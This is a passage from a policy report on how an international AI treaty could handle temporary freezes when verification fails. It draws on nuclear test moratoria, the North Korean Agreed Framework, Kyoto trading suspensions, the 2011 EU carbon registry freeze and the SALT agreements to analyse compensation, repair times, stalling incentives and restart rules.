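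The United States needed two weeks to resume underground testing in Nevada, where fallout restricted it to small explosions. Kennedy said in his *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption* that the program would also support research on detecting explosions. American atmospheric tests began only in late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet ones. Part of the delay was Kennedy's choice, but the United States had also dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific, and rebuilding them was slow and difficult. The pause ended in a burst of testing, with the two powers testing more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

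The experience left Washington wary of open-ended pauses. According to *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, when Moscow agreed to resume talks, Paul Nitze of the Defense Department saw a clear intent to establish another moratorium during the talks.

It also led the military to demand more in return for supporting the 1963 treaty, which banned tests everywhere except underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, would accept the treaty only with "adequate safeguards". Time reported that they wanted an aggressive program of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories and readiness to resume atmospheric testing promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. They also wanted better means of detecting violations. In *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, Kennedy (1963) promised all four, and the Senate approved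 the treaty two weeks later by 80 votes to 19.

A data center would be much easier to restart than a test site in the Pacific, because the chips stay in their racks and the staff can do permitted work during the standstill. But the first days matter more in AI, since a large site can finish a forbidden run before a slower rival has switched its chips back on. Khrushchev announced his decision to resume testing, and the explosions were easy to detect, whereas a government that resumed training in secret might gain months before anyone responded. The moratorium is therefore stronger evidence that a compliant party can lose its readiness than of how much that loss would matter in AI.

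### Fuel oil for idle reactors

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear program at Yongbyon and Taechon under a deal with the United States known as the Agreed Framework. It shut down a small working reactor, stopped building two larger ones and closed the plant that could extract plutonium from their fuel. International inspectors monitored the freeze. In return, an American-led consortium would build two modern power reactors that were less suited to producing weapons material, and until the first was ready, North Korea would receive up to 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year.

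The oil was meant to replace the energy that North Korea had given up. The working reactor had an electrical capacity of 5 megawatts, and the unfinished ones would have added 250. A typical power station burning 500,000 tons of oil over a year produces about 220 megawatts continuously, so the consortium was paying mostly for capacity that hadn't been built. Parties to an AI treaty would also have to decide whether to compensate owners for data centers that exist only as plans, and owners would have reason to exaggerate those plans.

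Oil deliveries often ran late, partly because the American share depended on annual votes in Congress. The new reactors fell years behind schedule. The freeze at the declared sites still held for eight years, until the United States accused North Korea in October 2002 of running a secret uranium enrichment program. The consortium stopped sending oil after the November shipment. In December North Korea ended the freeze, removed the inspectors' seals and cameras, and expelled the inspectors.

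This is reasonable evidence that compensation can help keep declared facilities idle, but it did not stop work elsewhere. It is weaker evidence on whether a rich country would accept payment for stopping its AI industry. The oil usually cost less than $100 million a year, which would cover the cost of powering off a single one-gigawatt site for about four days. Every party to an AI standstill would also be losing money at once, so there would be no obvious outsider to pay them.

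### Ways to lower the cost

Exemptions protect the public better than they protect investors. A hospital service running on 150 H100s needs about a quarter of a megawatt, so exempting it protects patients at little risk but barely reduces the losses of a one-gigawatt site. An exemption large enough to help the site's lenders would cover most of its chips, and inspectors would again have to work out what those chips were computing.

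The parties could instead insure one another through a shared fund. If they expected one 14-day power-off of ten gigawatts each year, full compensation would cost $3.5 billion, or about 0.4 percent of what the five American companies are investing in 2026. Covering only interest and upkeep would cost about $490 million. The smaller payment seems better because a fully compensated owner has little reason to hurry the repair. The fund could pay in instalments after inspectors confirm that the chips are off, much as Iran received its money under the 2013 deal. If contributions were based on registered chips, no legislature would have to vote money for a rival.

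But the fund would work only for short freezes. A flaw in a widely used chip could shut down 20 gigawatts for six months and cost $90 billion. The treaty should therefore limit the fund's payments, perhaps to the first 60 days of a freeze, and leave governments to decide how to support their own companies after that.

Standby rights would let a party prepare to resume, as the Joint Chiefs demanded in 1963. It could keep its engineers on the payroll, maintain the cooling and power equipment, hold its place in the queue for new chips and store a sealed checkpoint of any interrupted run. It could also be allowed to resume at once if inspectors confirmed that another party had broken the freeze. These rights would reassure a government that complying wouldn't leave it helpless, but they would also help one planning to break out.

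Those rights shouldn't include keeping chips powered on. At a one-gigawatt site, a standby load of 1 percent is ten megawatts, enough to run about 6,000 H100s. Inspectors could also no longer check compliance by looking for a meter reading close to zero.

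## How long repairs take and why a party might delay them

A standstill that lasts until verification is restored could end within weeks or run for years, depending on what has broken. An operator can update software overnight, but fixing a flaw in the silicon requires replacing the chip. The parties may also disagree about how urgent the repair is, because a freeze that harms one country can suit its rival.

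### Repair times by type of failure

Exposed signing keys are the quickest fault to fix if the chips can accept new ones. The manufacturer issues new keys, operators install them, and verifiers reject anything signed with the old ones. With an accurate chip register, this might take days or weeks. If the manufacturer burned the key permanently into the chip, the chip has to be replaced.

Software flaws take longer because engineers have to write a fix and test it on every affected model. In September 2024 Google researchers told the chipmaker AMD about a flaw in how its processors check their microcode, which is their low-level instructions. The flaw could undermine attestation. AMD sent its customers a fix 83 days later, and Google announced the flaw in February 2025. Operators then had to install the update and restart their servers. One case is weak evidence about the average, but three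 months seems a reasonable planning figure.

Hardware flaws are much harder to repair. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, a method for extracting a server's signing keys given physical access to it. It works on recent Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers could also defeat Nvidia's attestation for AI chips, which relies on those processors. Intel said in a security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), that its products are still not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and planned no mitigation, and that the software countermeasures the researchers suggested would probably be expensive. Intel can't repair the memory-encryption hardware with a microcode update, according to a post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation,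 and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

The chipmakers' position is reasonable in ordinary business, where customers trust a cloud company to guard its own buildings, but under a treaty the building's owner is the one under suspicion. A flaw that the manufacturer has no commercial reason to fix could therefore prolong a standstill indefinitely, unless the treaty or a government pays for the repair.

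A new processor usually takes several years to get from design to sale, and installing it takes more time. If a flaw affected five million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips, and factories could deliver 500,000 replacements a month, the swap alone would take ten months. A flaw in the host processor is easier to fix if a compatible replacement exists, because a typical AI server has only two host processors for its eight AI chips.

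Monitoring devices attached to existing chips could avoid some of this replacement. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one such device, a secure processor that oversees an AI chip, in less than two years. Installing it would take less time. At a site with 100,000 chips in about 12,500 servers, 50 teams that each fitted five servers a day would finish in 50 working days. But most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart surveyed need years of research first.

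| Failure | Repair | Rough time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed keys on chips that accept new ones | Issue new keys and reject the old | Days to weeks |
| Flaw in software or microcode | Write, test and install an update | One to six months |
| Faulty monitoring device with spares in stock | Replace it | Weeks |
| No secure monitoring device exists | Design, test, build and fit one | Two years or more |
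| Flaw in the chip's hardware | Design, make and install new chips | Two to five years |

Parties may be able to restore enough confidence without repairing the original fault. The TEE.fail attack requires physical access, so resident inspectors, cameras and seals could protect servers from further key theft within weeks. Verifiers would still need new keys, because an owner could have copied the old ones before these protections were in place. The treaty's text would determine whether guarded servers with new keys count as "restored". If it requires the chips themselves to be secure, the same flaw could cause a freeze of several years.

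Engineers can also start on a fix sooner if they hear about a flaw before it is published. According to CyberInsider, the researchers notified Intel, AMD and Nvidia between April and August 2025, two to six months before publication. A similar delay under a treaty would help engineers, but the manufacturer's home government might learn of the flaw months before its rivals did.

### What each month of delay is worth

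Even when engineers can repair a fault quickly, a government may prefer that they don't. Its monthly gain from delay is

B + W − C

where B is the benefit of its rival's halt, W is anything it gains from weak monitoring, and C is the cost of its own halt, mainly idle chips, interest and late products. A party with a positive balance gains from every extra month.

Suppose a leading country is building data centers five times as fast as a follower, and a growth freeze costs the leader $5 billion a month and the follower $1 billion. The leader values the follower's halt at $1 billion a month because the follower wasn't about to overtake it anyway. The follower values the leader's halt at $3 billion a month because it keeps the gap from widening.

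| Billions of dollars a month | B | W | C | Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest leader | 1 | 0 | 5 | −4 |
| Follower, if the leader is honest | 3 | 0 | 1 | +2 |
| Cheating leader | 1 | 6 | 5 | +2 |
| Follower, if the leader cheats | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the leader is honest, a six-month delay costs it $24 billion and gains the follower $12 billion. The leader could offer the follower $3 billion for each month it cut from the repair time, and both would be better off. But the leader would then be paying the follower for causing the delay, which would set a poor precedent for the next time a sensor breaks.

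The positions reverse if the leader can exploit the broken layer, for example by running forbidden research at a declared site where attestation no longer works. In the table, this secret research is worth $6 billion a month to the leader, more than the cost of the chips it leaves idle to appear compliant, so the leader now wants a slow repair. The follower gains nothing from a halt the leader isn't observing, so it should want a fast repair.

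The follower may not know that the leader is cheating, however. If it assigns probability q to the leader cheating, it expects a monthly balance of 3(1 − q) − 1, which stays positive until q reaches two-thirds. That threshold would be lower if the follower also counted the harm from the leader's secret progress. For a while both governments could be stalling, the leader because it is cheating and the follower because it believes the leader is not. Slow repair by one side is therefore poor evidence of which side is breaking the rules.

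The model leaves out the chance that a stalled repair destroys the treaty. If each month of delay carries a 5 percent risk that the leader withdraws, and the follower values the treaty at more than $40 billion, the expected loss exceeds its $2 billion gain. The follower has good reason to cooperate if it really fears a race, but not if it signed reluctantly.

### Why a long future makes states hold out

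Governments may also stall even when every month of delay hurts them. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon divided cooperation into two stages. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, then enforce it. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement is easier, because a state that cheats today can lose many years of cooperation. But they also bargain harder, because they expect to live with the terms for longer. Fearon modeled the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which delay hurts both sides and each waits for the other to give in.

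The parties to a repair have to bargain over whose factory makes the new sensors, where the data goes, how many inspectors may enter and who pays. Suppose better terms are worth $100 million a month to one government, and holding out costs it $500 million a month. If it expects the treaty to last two years, the better terms are worth $2.4 billion, and it could hold out for just under five months before the cost exceeded the gain. If it expects the treaty to last 20 years, they are worth $24 billion, and it could hold out for four years. These figures exclude interest and assume that the other side eventually concedes.

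Fearon was writing about reaching an agreement, whereas parties to a standstill already have one. This should make repairs easier to agree on, because the treaty can settle many of their terms before anything breaks. If the replacement has to collect the same data, under the same access rules and with the same division of costs, a party has much less to gain by holding out.

### Kyoto's suspended traders

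The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, capped industrialized countries' emissions from 2008 to 2012 and let them trade emissions credits. To trade, a country needed a reliable national system for estimating its emissions. If expert reviewers found a serious defect in that system, the treaty's enforcement branch could suspend the country from trading until it fixed the problem, even without finding that the country had exceeded its cap.

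| Country | Suspended | Reinstated | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greece | 17 April 2008 | 13 November 2008 | 7 |
| Croatia | 26 November 2009 | 8 February 2012 | 26 |
| Bulgaria | 28 June 2010 | 4 February 2011 | 7 |
| Romania | 27 August 2011 | 13 July 2012 | 10.5 |
| Ukraine | 12 October 2011 | 9 March 2012 | 5 |
| Lithuania | 21 December 2011 | 24 October 2012 | 10 |

Most of these repairs involved staff and paperwork. Greece had to show that a new team had taken over the data, that the ministry had deputies to cover staff turnover, and that it kept proper archives, according to UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008), published by the UN climate secretariat. Bulgaria's first repair plan failed because it didn't analyze what had gone wrong, as UNFCCC's *Informal information note by the secretariat* (2011) explains. Even governments that wanted to finish quickly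 needed at least five months.

The prospect of income from emissions trading probably sped up these repairs. Ukraine, the fastest, had sold more than 100 million tons of emission allowances since 2009, the most of any developed country, according to The Moscow Times' *More Ukraine Carbon Trade* (2012). Bulgaria expected its restored trading rights to raise money for its budget, Novinite reported. In September 2016, after the market for these credits had collapsed, the panel found Ukraine deficient again, partly because it had filed a report late. Ukraine was still filing progress reports ten months later, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Ukraine's two cases involved different faults, so comparing them only suggests that the income mattered.

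Slovakia's case makes it harder to credit the suspensions with speeding up repairs. The panel found Slovakia's national system deficient in August 2012 but let the country keep trading, because the fault didn't affect the conditions for taking part. Slovakia took 10.5 months to clear the finding, about as long as Romania and Lithuania, which the panel had suspended. UNFCCC's *Informal information note by the secretariat* (2013) suggests this took so long partly because the panel was waiting for the experts' next annual review, which they didn't publish until June 2013.

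Much of the time was spent waiting for someone to approve the repair. Romania asked for reinstatement on 26 March 2012 and got it 109 days later, a wait that made up about a third of its suspension, going by the dates in the UNFCCC's note on Romania (2012). Ukraine waited 46 days, including a deferral while the panel sought expert advice, according to the UNFCCC's note on Ukraine (2012). The panel refused Lithuania's June 2012 application but reinstated the country within four weeks of a special two-day visit by experts in late September, according to the UNFCCC's note on Lithuania (2012). An AI treaty could save months by having reviewers on call.

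Croatia, by contrast, disputed the rule itself. It wanted to add 3.5 million tons to its baseline emissions, which would have given it about 16.6 million tons of extra allowances because its cap was 95 percent of the baseline for five years. Croatia appealed in January 2010 and refused to file a repair plan. The treaty's member states ran out of time to decide the appeal at their meeting that December, and Croatia withdrew it in August 2011. It filed a plan that November, and the panel reinstated Croatia 89 days later, according to the UNFCCC's note on Croatia (2012). Croatia seems to have been holding out for better terms, as Fearon describes, and this failed partly because the suspension stayed in force during the appeal.

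For an AI treaty, the Kyoto cases are good evidence of how slowly governments repair a reporting system but weak evidence about deliberate stalling. Under Kyoto, only the deficient country lost its trading rights, so delaying repairs did not hold back its rivals. An AI standstill would freeze every party, so a deficient party could gain by prolonging it.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 to 1990

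The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, on 3 July 1974. Negotiators produced the text in about five weeks, but the treaty took over 16 years to enter into force.

The limit took effect in 1976, and both countries had tested larger weapons in the meantime. The White House announced on 31 March that it would observe the limit, a day before Moscow published its pledge, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 5117 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. *Pravda*'s report on the American statement left out the administration's explanation that ratification had to wait for a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. President Ford sent both treaties to the Senate in July, but neither country ratified them for many years.

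Verification depended on seismic stations that recorded distant explosions. An explosion in hard rock produces a stronger signal than an equal one in soft rock, so analysts needed to know the geology of each test site and the true yields of some past explosions. The treaty required both countries to exchange this information, but only when they exchanged ratification documents. The United States hesitated to ratify because it couldn't measure Soviet tests accurately, and without ratification it couldn't get the data that would have improved its measurements.

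In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Ifft, an American negotiator, describes leaks to newspaper columnists alleging that the Soviet Union was cheating. Government scientists couldn't refute the allegations because the same readings could support a yield above or below the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) also alleged Soviet violations. The two governments had agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, which made a clear accusation even harder. British seismologists made more allowance for the hard rock under the Soviet site and got lower yields. After years of argument, experts accepted that the British estimates were more accurate. Ifft didn't know whether the Soviet Union had ever exceeded the limit.

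Moscow's public position in the 1980s was that the United States should ratify what it had signed and negotiate a complete test ban. On this view, the United States was using the verification dispute to protect its test program. Ifft's account partly supports this, because advocates of testing feared that the treaty would lead to a complete ban, and President Reagan offered to fix the verification rules while the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was pressing him to stop testing altogether. But the Soviet side had also resisted monitoring. Timerbaev, a senior Soviet negotiator, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that Soviet agencies wanted a sliding scale that allowed a few very large tests each year. The delegation dropped the idea partly because it would have required strict monitoring that Moscow wasn't prepared to accept. By 1976, however, Moscow had agreed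 to American observers at some large peaceful explosions.

Both governments were therefore partly responsible for the delay. Each could keep testing below 150 kilotons, so each additional month of waiting did almost nothing to disadvantage either of them.

Progress was quick once both leaders wanted it. Talks on new verification rules began in November 1987. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. They calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed a cable in a nearby hole. The two sides agreed on new rules in June 1990, 31 months after the talks began, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty entered into force on 11 December that year.

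The case fits an AI standstill only loosely. Both sides were observing an ordinary limit before full verification had started, whereas a standstill would be an extra freeze after verification had failed. Everyone could detect a large explosion, and the dispute was about its exact size. A test of 200 kilotons instead of 150 would have changed the military balance very little, but one forbidden training run might matter a great deal. The two powers could therefore argue about test-site geology for a decade without much harm, while an AI treaty probably wouldn't survive a dispute of that length.

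### Ways to speed up a repair

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country found deficient had three months to submit a repair plan, and the panel was expected to assess it within four weeks. An AI treaty could require the responsible party to list the affected chips within seven days, hand over samples and design documents within 30, and open a test site within 60. A government can meet these deadlines if it chooses. A deadline for a working fix would be less useful, because engineers can miss it despite an honest effort, which lets a party that is stalling blame technical difficulties. The treaty should also set a deadline for the inspectors' decision, given how long Romania waited under Kyoto.

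Milestones need a consequence. When Croatia ignored its three-month deadline, the panel could do little more than report the matter to the member states.

Joint repair teams are the best remedy for honest disagreement. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the 1988 experiments with making ratification possible, and engineers who have tested a device together should find it easier to agree on whether it works. Daley proposes that joint tests of AI verification use threat models agreed beforehand, disclosed funding and independent replication, with a jointly trusted panel for sensitive work. But a joint team learns a lot about its hosts' chips, including how to break them. To limit this risk, the team could work on sample chips in a neutral laboratory and leave the live data centers to inspectors. The treaty should also require parties to share the technical data needed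 for the repair at the start, so that nobody has to accept a repair before seeing the evidence for it.

A spare verification system reduces the gain from stalling. In the earlier example, if a spare could take over after one month, the follower's gain would fall from $12 billion to $2 billion, and the leader's loss from $24 billion to $4 billion. If a failure like this happened once every five years, the leader would save an average of $4 billion a year. The quickest spare is more inspection, backed by whistleblowers and interviews. Scher and Thiergart find that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. Stockpiled network taps would also help if they came from a different manufacturer and used different signature mathematics, so that one flaw couldn't disable both systems. But a spare must exist before the failure, and a follower that expects to gain from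 delays may be reluctant to help pay for it.

The treaty could also impose a heavier freeze on a party that obstructs the repair. At the earlier estimate of $750 million per gigawatt per month, powering off 2.7 gigawatts would cancel the follower's $2 billion gain. The treaty could instead let the cooperating party resume some frozen work under close inspection, which would reduce what the obstructing party gains from its rival's halt. If the follower's benefit falls in proportion, letting the leader resume two-thirds of its work would remove the gain. This adds no financial cost, but it brings back some of the risk that justified the freeze. A power-off seems safer, although under the MIRI draft the obstructing government might be able to veto it.

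The spare system looks like the most valuable of these remedies because it works whether or not a delay is deliberate. Milestones and joint teams are easy enough to set up that they are worth adopting too.

### When nobody can prove obstruction

Obstruction can look much like ordinary engineering trouble, in which parts arrive late, fixes fail and security officials refuse visas without explaining why. Daley warns that some technical challenges to a verification system will expose real defects, while others will be "killer amendments" presented as engineering requirements. A government can delay a repair by working slowly on its own chips or by repeatedly finding fault with the other side's solution.

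Repeated delays are evidence that a party is stalling, but weaker evidence than they may seem. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a party is stalling. An honest party misses any given milestone 30 percent of the time, and a stalling one 80 percent of the time. After one missed milestone, the probability of stalling rises to 40 percent. After two it is 64 percent, and after three it is 83 percent. An accusation made after three missed milestones would therefore be wrong about one time in six. The true error rate would probably be higher, because a difficult repair can cause an honest party to miss several milestones in a row.

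A treaty can avoid much of this problem if its consequences don't depend on motive. Kyoto's panel suspended countries because their accounts were deficient, without deciding whether they had meant to deceive. An AI treaty could likewise attach consequences to facts that inspectors can confirm, such as a locked door or a missing set of chip samples. The responsible party could get an extension if the joint team agreed that the cause was technical. A government that rejects a repair could have 30 days to demonstrate the repair's weakness on test hardware, and its objection would lapse if it failed to do so.

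This approach will still penalize some honest governments, so the first consequences should be mild and easy to reverse. A party that misses one milestone might lose its payments from the shared compensation fund until it catches up, while a power-off should require several clear refusals. A party that stalls carefully could meet every formal deadline and still work slowly. The treaty can't do much about that beyond requiring that a spare system be kept ready, so that slow repairs don't prolong the freeze.

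## Restart, expiry and escalation

A standstill clause needs a restart test and a default rule. The restart test is the agreed proof that a repair works, and the default rule settles what happens if the parties have not agreed by the deadline. The default rule matters even if they agree before then, because each government bargains over the repair knowing what it will get by refusing to agree.

### Proving that a repair works

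The party whose equipment failed has the strongest reason to declare it fixed, so it shouldn't judge its own repair. Its rival will look hardest for remaining faults but may also gain from inventing them. A sensible arrangement would have the rival's engineers choose the attacks used to test the repair, a joint team carry them out, and the technical body score the results against a pass mark written into the treaty. A pass should end the freeze automatically, because under the MIRI draft either government could veto a separate decision to restart.

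The parties can set a numerical pass mark for a repaired layer. Suppose they want 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 95 percent of violations. Inspectors plant forbidden jobs on a test cluster without telling the people who run the detection system. If the system catches 59 out of 59, it passes, because a system that caught only 95 percent of violations would do this less than 5 percent of the time. But a repaired system that catches 99 percent would fail the same test 45 percent of the time. With 181 planted jobs and four permitted misses, that system would pass about 96 percent of the time, and the parties would have the same confidence in the result. At ten jobs a day, the longer test takes about 18 days instead of six, which seems worth it when a false failure could prolong the freeze by months.

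A test like this covers only the attacks somebody thought of. Extra inspection for the first few months after the restart would give some protection against the others.

### Europe's carbon registries, 2011

In January 2011 the European Union froze part of its carbon market because it could no longer trust the records. Large emitters in the EU must hold one allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide they release. Each country kept its companies' allowances in an electronic registry, and thieves had broken into several of these registries. EurActiv's *Great carbon theft may have netted €28m of permits* reported that up to 2 million allowances, worth as much as €14 each, were missing, including 475,000 from the Czech registry.

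The European Commission suspended transfers in every national registry at 19:00 on 19 January, initially for one week. Companies could still receive allowances and surrender them to cover their emissions. The missing allowances made up less than 0.02 percent of those in circulation, according to Mondo Visione's *Emissions Trading* (2011), which reproduces the Commission's answers to questions. Futures trading continued, so the freeze stopped less than a fifth of the market's normal daily volume.

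On 24 January the Commission and the member states agreed on minimum security requirements, which they kept confidential. The European Commission's *Statement on the suspension of the EU ETS national registries* (2011) required each country to submit an independent report confirming that its registry met them. The Commission reopened a registry once it had reviewed the report and had "reasonable assurances", a lower standard than proof. The registries of France, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and the United Kingdom reopened first, on 4 February, after 16 days, as the European Commission's *Update on transitional measure* (2011) announced. Fifteen registries were open by 7 March. Lithuania's reopened last, on 20 April, 91 days after the suspension began, according to OPCOM's *EU ETS Registries* (2011).

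Nobody had robbed the German registry, but it stayed shut until the European Commission had checked its security. Closing registries that had not been robbed served a purpose, because many others had neglected their security. *Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS* (Sartor, 2011) found that by 24 January only half of the 27 member states had adopted security rules in force since October. The registries that thieves had entered were thought to belong to states that had not adopted the rules. Within three months of the suspension, every working registry had passed the Commission's check. The prospect of reopening probably made the late states comply sooner, although some would have complied anyway.

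Allowances stolen before the freeze generally stayed valid after reopening, and the Commission said it had no authority to publish their serial numbers, which left buyers nervous. Parties to an AI treaty would likewise have to decide whether attestations that chips signed before the repair are still valid. The restart should therefore include a fresh chip count and a list of earlier training runs that inspectors no longer consider verified.

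The European case was easier than an AI standstill would be. The Commission had legal power over the registries, and the member states endorsed the suspension unanimously. Stolen allowances couldn't leave the registry system, but a forbidden model can be copied anywhere. Most importantly, France gained no advantage over Lithuania by reopening 75 days earlier.

The same interval could matter a great deal in AI. Under a treaty that capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP, a site with 100,000 H100s could complete six runs at the cap in 75 days. Restarting all sites together would avoid this head start, but the slowest party could hold everyone back. The treaty could instead restart sites as they pass and limit how far one party can get ahead. For example, the share of its frozen capacity that a party runs might be allowed to exceed the share its rival has cleared by 20 percentage points at first,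 and by ten more points each month. Even if the rival cleared nothing, the other party would be allowed to run all of its capacity after eight months.

### Three default rules

| Rule at the deadline | What happens | Who gains by waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lapse | Frozen work resumes with the layer still broken | A party that wants to exploit the fault, or is impatient to start large runs |
| Continue | The freeze stays as it is | The party that loses less from the freeze than its rival does |
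| Tighten | Further restrictions begin | A party with few affected chips whose rival has many |

A fixed term with renewal by consent is a lapse rule, because either party can end the freeze by withholding its consent. It gives lenders an end date and lets a government sign without fearing a permanent ban. But if a freeze ends on day 60 whether or not the repair is finished, a party that helps finish it by day 50 gains only ten days of work. If the party does nothing, it can still resume work on day 60, without being monitored through the repaired layer.

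A continue rule prevents a party from escaping restraint by stalling, but it also lets a party that benefits from delay stall to keep its rival restrained. In the earlier stalling example, the follower gained $2 billion from each month of delay, and under this rule it could keep gaining that amount indefinitely.

The measures can tighten in steps. More frequent inspection comes first because it stops no work and partly replaces the lost information. If the repair deadline passes, the technical body could restrict the connections between affected chips. Powering the chips off, the most disruptive step, would come last. But more frequent inspection won't help if the problem is that inspectors have lost access, so the first step would then have to be remote metering or a shutdown.

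### Finke's exit conditions

Finke examined how a whole treaty limiting AI development might end, rather than a temporary freeze within one. None of the eight agreements he surveyed, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, sets criteria for voiding it entirely. Most only explain how a state can leave. Finke therefore graded seven possible approaches on four qualities: whether the condition is accurate, meaning it is met only when the risk has really fallen; whether it is verifiable, meaning there is no doubt about whether it has been met; how much freedom it leaves governments; and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully. Five of the seven approaches follow.

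| Approach | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

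Finke ranks accuracy highest, followed by national freedom. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the training limit. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. The agreement would therefore lapse by default. Finke acknowledges that a fixed term has a weakness, since developers can prepare for the end date and lobbyists know when to apply pressure.

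A party could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a large data center so far took about four months, so if a country outside the treaty started building one, the parties would have just enough time to respond. Four months is longer than a 60-day freeze but far shorter than the years needed to replace a flawed chip. A government facing a hardware repair could therefore give notice on the first day of a standstill and leave the treaty long before the restart test. Drafters might reasonably bar a party from withdrawing solely because of a standstill until the freeze has lasted a year, although that would make the treaty harder to sign.

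Finke's trade-off between accuracy and verifiability should be milder for a restart test, because engineers can check whether a meter is working again, whereas experts may argue for years about whether advanced AI is safe.

His proposal has no emergency procedure. The draft by Scher and colleagues has one, which lets the Director-General impose certain urgent changes for 30 days before the Council must approve them. A limit like this gives governments time to investigate and prevents one official from creating a lasting freeze. Thirty days may be enough to replace exposed signing keys, but not to fix most software or any hardware. For those repairs, the emergency period only delays the dispute over whether to continue the freeze. If the freeze lapses unless governments vote to continue it, one government's refusal ends it.

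### SALT I: a five-year freeze that lasted longer

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea for five years, unless a fuller agreement replaced it, and Article VII required the parties to keep negotiating one. Each side used satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022).

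The two governments observed a separate standstill while the agreement awaited approval in Washington. The Justice Department's *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* records that American government lawyers concluded the president could order it without violating a law against disarming by executive action alone. A president would have less room to act on AI, because the government owned the missiles, while companies own most AI chips.

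The Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977, before its replacement, SALT II, was finished. In late September, each government had announced that it would keep to the old limits while talks continued, provided the other did the same. Neither had to ratify a new treaty or ask its legislature for an extension. The arrangement lasted until May 1986, when the United States formally gave up observing the Interim Agreement, more than 13 years after the agreement took effect.

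The freeze probably lasted because it restricted both sides so little. It counted launchers but not warheads, so the United States could keep fitting several warheads to each missile. The press report *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics* says Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Senate that the Soviets had also used the loopholes fully and stayed at the upper limits. An AI freeze that stopped new data centers but not training would be similarly easy to prolong and would accomplish as little. Satellites also kept working after the agreement expired, whereas an AI standstill reaches its deadline because a means of checking is still broken.

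### Reagan's interim restraint, 1982 to 1986

Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, but the Senate never approved it. Carter announced in 1980 that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. In May 1982 Ronald Reagan, who had attacked the treaty as a candidate, promised not to "undercut" the existing agreements "so long as the Soviet Union shows equal restraint". Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* reports that Moscow again agreed to abide by the treaty.

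Neither government had defined equal restraint. In *US Interim Restraint Policy*, a 1985 memorandum, Reagan's national security adviser, McFarlane, pointed out that "no undercut" might allow breaches as long as they could be reversed, whereas compliance meant observing every provision. Until then, the United States had dismantled mainly old Titan missiles and Polaris submarines, but he warned that it would soon have to destroy modern weapons to stay within the limits as new submarines arrived.

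On 10 June 1985 Reagan gave the policy another chance. He said the Soviets had broken several provisions of SALT II but would get more time to correct the violations that could be corrected (Reagan Library, 1985). For those that couldn't be undone, such as flight tests of a second new land-based missile, he reserved the right to respond proportionately. He also agreed to dismantle a Poseidon submarine when the next Trident submarine went to sea.

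Reagan ended the policy on 27 May 1986. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260* gives continuing Soviet violations as the main reason, including a prohibited missile and encrypted test data that made SALT II harder to verify. It also cites Moscow's failure to meet two other tests, which were to reverse its military buildup and to negotiate seriously. The United States exceeded the SALT II limit on 28 November, when it deployed its 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles.

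The Soviet Union requested a special meeting in July 1986 to discuss the decision. At the meeting, the United States promised to deploy no more long-range missiles and bombers, and no more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union, as long as the threat didn't change significantly. It also invited the Soviets to join a new arrangement of mutual restraint. The Soviets rejected the offer and called the American approach unfair, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 236*. This is the American account, and it doesn't give the Soviets' reasons. After the bomber's deployment, the Soviet Union said it would keep to the SALT II limits for the time being.

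Some of the American charges were sound. The directive called the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk a violation of the treaty on missile defenses, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that it was. The directive also alleged a likely breach of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, but that charge depended on yield estimates that experts later found too high. Nobody outside the two governments could tell the sound charges from the weak ones, and the promised restraint depended on one side's judgment of whether the other had complied.

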